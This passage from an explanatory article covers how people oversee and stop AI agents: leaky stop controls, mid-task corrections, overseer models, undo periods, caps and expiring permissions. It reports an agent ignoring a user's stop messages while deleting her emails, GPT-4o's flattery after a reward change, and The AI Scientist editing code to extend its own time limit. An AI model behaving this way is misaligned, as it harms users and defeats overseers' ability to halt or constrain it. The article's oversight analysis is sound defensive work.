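The second fault was that messages did not stop the agent. Neither source explains why. The harness may have held the messages until the agent finished its current turn, or the model may have read them and carried on. Fixing only the first fault would have saved these emails, but Yue still could not have stopped the agent from her phone the next time it made a mistake. Fixing only the second would have limited the loss to the first minute or two.

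Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button is useless unless the user can tell what an agent has done and when to pause it. Yue knew both. She noticed the problem, understood it and decided to act within about a minute, and nearly all the remaining delay came from putting the decision into effect.

### Stop controls that leave work running

Purpose-built stop controls can fail too. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents, against four conditions:

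- While the agent waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
- When a paused run resumes, it does not repeat what it has already done.
- Once the user sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, nothing more from it takes effect.

None of the six frameworks met all four. The most common failure happens when an agent starts two actions in the same step. Suppose the shop's agent asks the owner to approve a $900 refund and at the same time emails the customer to confirm it. The framework holds the refund, but the email goes out during the pause. If the owner then rejects the refund, the customer already has a written promise. All five frameworks that offer approval before an action had this fault. The sixth, CrewAI, offers review only after the action.

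Cancelling often made the framework stop waiting for a tool but left the tool running, so it finished its work unobserved. Time limits had the same weakness in several frameworks. One framework avoided this by not allowing time limits on tools it could not cancel.

Khan ran these tests with small programs and no language model, so the faults lie in the frameworks. How often they cause harm depends on the plans that models make. In 215 of 1,200 runs with real models, an action went ahead despite the pause. This happened every time the model's plan placed the action beside an approval request. In a more natural set of customer-service tasks, however, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not show.

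### Changing an agent's task midway

After receiving a message, an agent still has to change what it does. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a map and a discussion forum. They rewrote each task as a faulty first request and a later message that added a missing detail, corrected a wrong one or retracted an unnecessary one. The message arrived after the agent had taken 60 percent as many actions as it took when given only the first request.

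The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly. The figures in brackets are for agents that never received the message. These agents succeed only if the faulty request happens to lead to the right result.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
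| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

Every model used the messages, and most of the successful runs finished within about ten further actions. But even the best model failed on nearly half the tasks. In one failure, a user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip should start at Randyland, an attraction in Pittsburgh. The agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong route.

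Zou and colleagues did not report how the agents did when given the complete request from the start, so the results do not show how much of the difficulty comes from the interruption. Some of the tasks may have been too hard even without the interruption. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably better at using websites.

Late messages did not lower every model's completion rate. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47 percent of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57 percent when it came four-fifths of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47 to 42 percent and Qwen3 from 32 to 28 percent, but these drops amount to eight and six tasks and could be due to chance.

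The benchmark's retractions only removed a detail of the task, such as an extra search filter. No message told the agent to abandon the task, so the benchmark does not test the order Yue gave.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

An agent may spend minutes reasoning before it acts, and a correction can arrive during that time. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2026, first released in October 2025), Wu, Miroyan and colleagues interrupted open models in three ways, 10 to 90 percent of the way through their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems.

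In the first, they cut the model's reasoning short and made it answer. The earlier they cut it, the worse the answers generally were. But on hard problems the models often kept reasoning in the answer, making it up to ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks they reasoned in code comments. The software that runs a model can always halt it by generating no more text, so this behaviour matters only to a user who wants a quick answer.

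In the second, they asked the model to hurry. This reduced accuracy only slightly on easy problems, but on hard ones some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and answered wrongly, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percent.

In the third, they corrected the problem itself, for example by changing the lowest possible score in a programming task from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the correction came late. Many of the models treated the correction as doubtful and kept returning to the original wording, even though they had been instructed to expect updates. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, eliminated the loss of accuracy on two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on harder problems and programming.

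With this sentence, continuing usually took less reasoning than starting again. On programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B never used more than 110 percent of its normal amount of reasoning in total. Restarting after an interruption at the 90 percent mark would have brought the total to about 190 percent.

The main tests used fairly small models, because outside researchers cannot insert text into the reasoning of most commercial ones. The test problems also involved no actions, so a late correction could waste reasoning but left nothing to undo.

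### One chance to step in

An overseer who reviews each irreversible action before it happens can prevent mistakes, if the overseer recognises them in time. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well language models do this job. Its agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders, sent emails and adjusted stock. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated refund policy stored beside the current one.

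The overseer followed a recorded run step by step, without knowing how it ended. Before each irreversible action, and before the agent declared the task finished, the overseer could let the action through or replace it with another. It could make only one replacement per run. The original agent then continued alone from that point five times. As a control, the researchers also restarted the agent five times from the same point with its own action. The overseer's score is the difference between the two success rates, so it gets no credit for runs that would have recovered anyway.

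The test had 62 runs that were going to fail and 25 that were going to succeed.

| Overseer | Stepped in on failing runs | Gain in success on those runs | False alarms | Text written per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 5,906 tokens |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 8,660 tokens |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 1,732 tokens |
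| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 1,766 tokens |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 1,008 tokens |

The overseers stepped in on almost every failing run but rescued fewer than half. Noticing a problem was evidently easier than choosing the right moment to step in and the right replacement. Some failures also combined several mistakes, which no single action could repair.

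As an overseer with one chance to intervene, GPT-6.1 Sol often stepped in too early. In 81 percent of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, instead of correcting the agent's action. The agent could then make the same mistake later, when the overseer could no longer intervene. When the same model saw the whole run afterwards and knew that it had failed, its correction raised success by 45.2 points. A good correction after a run is therefore weak evidence that a model can intervene well during one, but only this model, of the four tested in both roles, showed a clear difference between them.

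The overseers had no time pressure because the simulated shop paused while they thought. In a working shop, their thinking time would add to the execution gap. At 100 tokens per second, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would add about 25 minutes to a run, which had 17 checks on average, and GPT-6.1 Sol would add about 3. The two overseers that did best also wrote the most, so better oversight may be slower.

### Withdrawing a model update

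Correction is slower when the fault is in the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI gave the dates in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

| Date | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| 24 and 25 April | Releases the update |
| 26 and 27 April | Monitors use and feedback, and concludes by Sunday 27 April that the model is not behaving as intended |
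| Late on 27 April | Changes the system prompt to reduce the problem |
| 28 April | Begins to restore the previous version |
| 29 April | Completes the change, after about 24 hours |

The correction took four to five days from the first release, and more than half of that time passed before OpenAI reached its conclusion. Changing the system prompt quickly fixed part of the problem. The full fix was to restore the old model, which was possible because OpenAI had kept it, and this took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Neither fix could withdraw advice that people had already followed.

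Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests the company used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. The test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called that the wrong decision.

Part of the cause was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. A user can rate an answer within seconds, but may need weeks to discover that the advice was bad. Collecting more ratings would not have corrected this, because flattering answers tend to be rated well. OpenAI said that it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the numerical results are good, and would let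 some users try new versions first.

### Holding only what cannot be undone

The simplest way to make slow correction effective is to keep the agent from doing anything irreversible until the overseer has had time to respond. Pausing the entire job wastes time when some of the remaining work doesn't depend on the held action. Suppose a job takes 12 minutes and includes an email that needs approval, followed by 5 minutes of work that doesn't depend on the email. If approval takes 30 minutes, the job takes 42 minutes when everything is paused and 37 when only the email is held. If approval takes 5 minutes, the totals are 17 and 12. The time saved is the length of the wait or of the independent work, whichever is shorter.

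The independent work must not include other irreversible actions, or the agent will repeat the fault of the refund email. Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program through which every action with an outside effect must pass. It holds actions during a pause, discards rejected ones, ignores repeats and blocks anything from a cancelled run. In the tests, it stopped every violation Khan had measured and let approved actions through, adding about a millisecond per action.

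The gate can hold only actions that pass through it, so it cannot hold an email that an agent sends through a program that bypasses the gate. As with any delayed write, the software should recheck an approved action's conditions before carrying it out.

### Reversing part of a job

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it takes to reverse them. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is exactly reversible, because the agent can delete it. The agent can only compensate for a sent email with a correction, or for a booked ticket with a cancellation that may carry a fee. It cannot reverse a settled payment or the deletion of the only copy of something.

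When a user changes a request midway, one method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and that the agent cannot exactly undo. It reverses or compensates for everything from that action onwards, then replans the rest. In 1,008 runs on tasks such as organising an event, the method matched the quality of a complete restart and discarded about one-fifteenth as many completed steps. The tools were simulated and had labels stating how reversible they were, but real tools usually lack such labels.

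The method can still undo too much. If step 3 of 12 conflicts with the new request, the method also reverses the nine steps after it, including those that were still right. A guest who received a correct invitation at step 8 might then receive a cancellation and a second invitation. Recording which steps depend on which would avoid this, but the record would have to be kept accurate.

Some actions become reversible if the system delays them. Many email programs wait a few seconds before sending, and many services keep deleted items in a bin for a while. Yue's agent used a command to trash messages, so she may have been able to recover some of them, though neither source reports this.

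The best length for such an undo period depends on how fast the overseer responds. Let p be the share of actions that are wrong, L the loss from each wrong one, c the cost of delaying an action by an hour, and m the overseer's average response time. If response times vary at random in the same way as the lifetimes in the survival formula, the chance that nobody has responded after D hours is e^(−D/m), and the expected cost per action is

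p · L · e^(−D/m) + c · D

which is smallest at

D = m · ln(p · L / (c · m))

Suppose 2 percent of the shop's emails are wrong, a wrong one costs $500, each hour of delay costs $1, and the owner takes an hour on average to respond. Without an undo period, the expected loss is $10 per email. The best undo period is 2.3 hours, which reduces the expected loss to $3.30, including $2.30 for the delay. If each hour of delay costs $10 or more, it is better to have no undo period.

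The formula assumes that the owner eventually notices every mistake. If the owner notices only half, the best undo period falls to 1.6 hours and the cost rises to $7.60. The undo period only adds delay if nobody checks for mistakes during it.

### Caps and expiring permissions

A cap on how fast an agent may act limits the harm it can do before anyone responds. If the agent can take at most r irreversible actions per minute and the oversight delay is τ minutes, it can take at most r · τ such actions in that time. If OpenClaw had been limited to ten deletions a minute, Yue would have lost at most 50 emails in five minutes of uncontrolled work. But at that rate, deleting 5,000 emails that she wanted removed would have taken more than eight hours.

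A cap on the total works however long the user is away, because an agent that must ask again after every 100 deletions can never delete more than 100 without permission. But the same clean-up would need 49 further approvals, and a user asked that many times is likely to stop reading the requests.

An agent must not be able to change its own limits. Passi and Singh describe a test by the company Sakana AI of The AI Scientist, a system that carries out research projects. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit set in software that the agent could not edit would have held.

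Permissions can also expire unless someone renews them, like the leases described earlier. The agent then stops even if an order to stop is lost or no overseer is there to send one. If a permission lasts ten minutes and the agent is limited to ten deletions a minute, it can make at most 100 deletions after the last renewal.

Permissions that expire sooner stop a faulty agent sooner, but they need more renewals, and each missed renewal interrupts an agent that was doing nothing wrong. If software renews the permissions automatically, a renewal no longer shows that a person has checked the agent. The renewal system can also fail, as it did in the AWS outage.

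### Stopping agents that start other agents

Many agents hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which may start others. Stopping the first agent does not necessarily stop the others, just as cancelling a framework's run did not always stop its tools. A sub-agent may even keep working because it receives no further instructions.

When an order to stop passes down a chain of agents, each level adds delay. If every agent checks on the one above it every 30 seconds, an agent three levels down may carry on for 90 seconds. If they all check one shared record every 30 seconds instead, the longest delay is 30 seconds at any depth. A gate that checks the record before every outside action removes that delay for new actions, but not for those already under way.

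The shared record has to list every sub-agent and background job, and the operator must decide what agents do when they cannot read it. If they stop, one fault halts all the work, but if they continue, the fault prevents anyone from stopping them. Sub-agents should also share one cap, or an agent could multiply its allowance by splitting the job among 20 of them.

An organisation can impose these measures only on agents it controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that when several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment, none of them controls all the agents. If the shop's agent asks a courier company's agent to arrange deliveries, the shop's owner can stop new requests but needs the courier's cooperation to cancel those already made. On the open internet, the organisations may have no agreement to rely on.

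### Revoking outdated work

Servers that run a model can also deliver output from a plan that the user has since changed. When the plan changes, the harness cancels its request and sends a new one, but text from the old request may already be waiting for delivery. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cancelled 18 requests on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and still received 170 more tokens from them. If such text contains a tool call, the harness may carry out an action from the abandoned plan.

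The RETIRE system gives each plan a version number and checks it before any output leaves the server. When the plan changes, the old number becomes invalid, so the server sends no more output from the old plan, even if its computation has not fully stopped. The new plan can begin before the old plan's clean-up ends and can reuse finished work on text that both plans share. In one set of tests, this cut the median time to the new plan's first output from 1.13 to 0.95 seconds.

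The benefit is greatest when changes come quickly. Zhang and colleagues replayed the timing of the two busiest minutes in a month of records from coding agents, when users changed plans 24 times. With ordinary cancellation, the server delivered about 40,000 tokens from abandoned plans, and over three trials only three of the nine final plans made any progress. With RETIRE, it delivered none, and all nine made progress. RETIRE slowed text generation by about 1 percent.

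RETIRE controls only what leaves the server. It cannot affect an email that the harness has already sent, so it supplements a gate on outside actions but cannot replace one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

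These duties do not yet apply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

Many agents will remain outside these rules, which depend on how an agent is used. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, whereas a typical customer-service agent mainly has to meet transparency duties. An agent that tidies a personal inbox, like Yue's, would not normally be required to have a stop button.

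The Act does not specify how soon a person must respond, how quickly a stop must take effect, or whether actions already under way may finish. Technical standards could fill in some of this, but the one on human oversight was still a confidential draft in April 2026, when Nannini and colleagues wrote. Until a standard or a court settles the question, a provider could argue that a stop button meets the requirement if it takes effect at the end of the agent's current step, even when that step lasts an hour.
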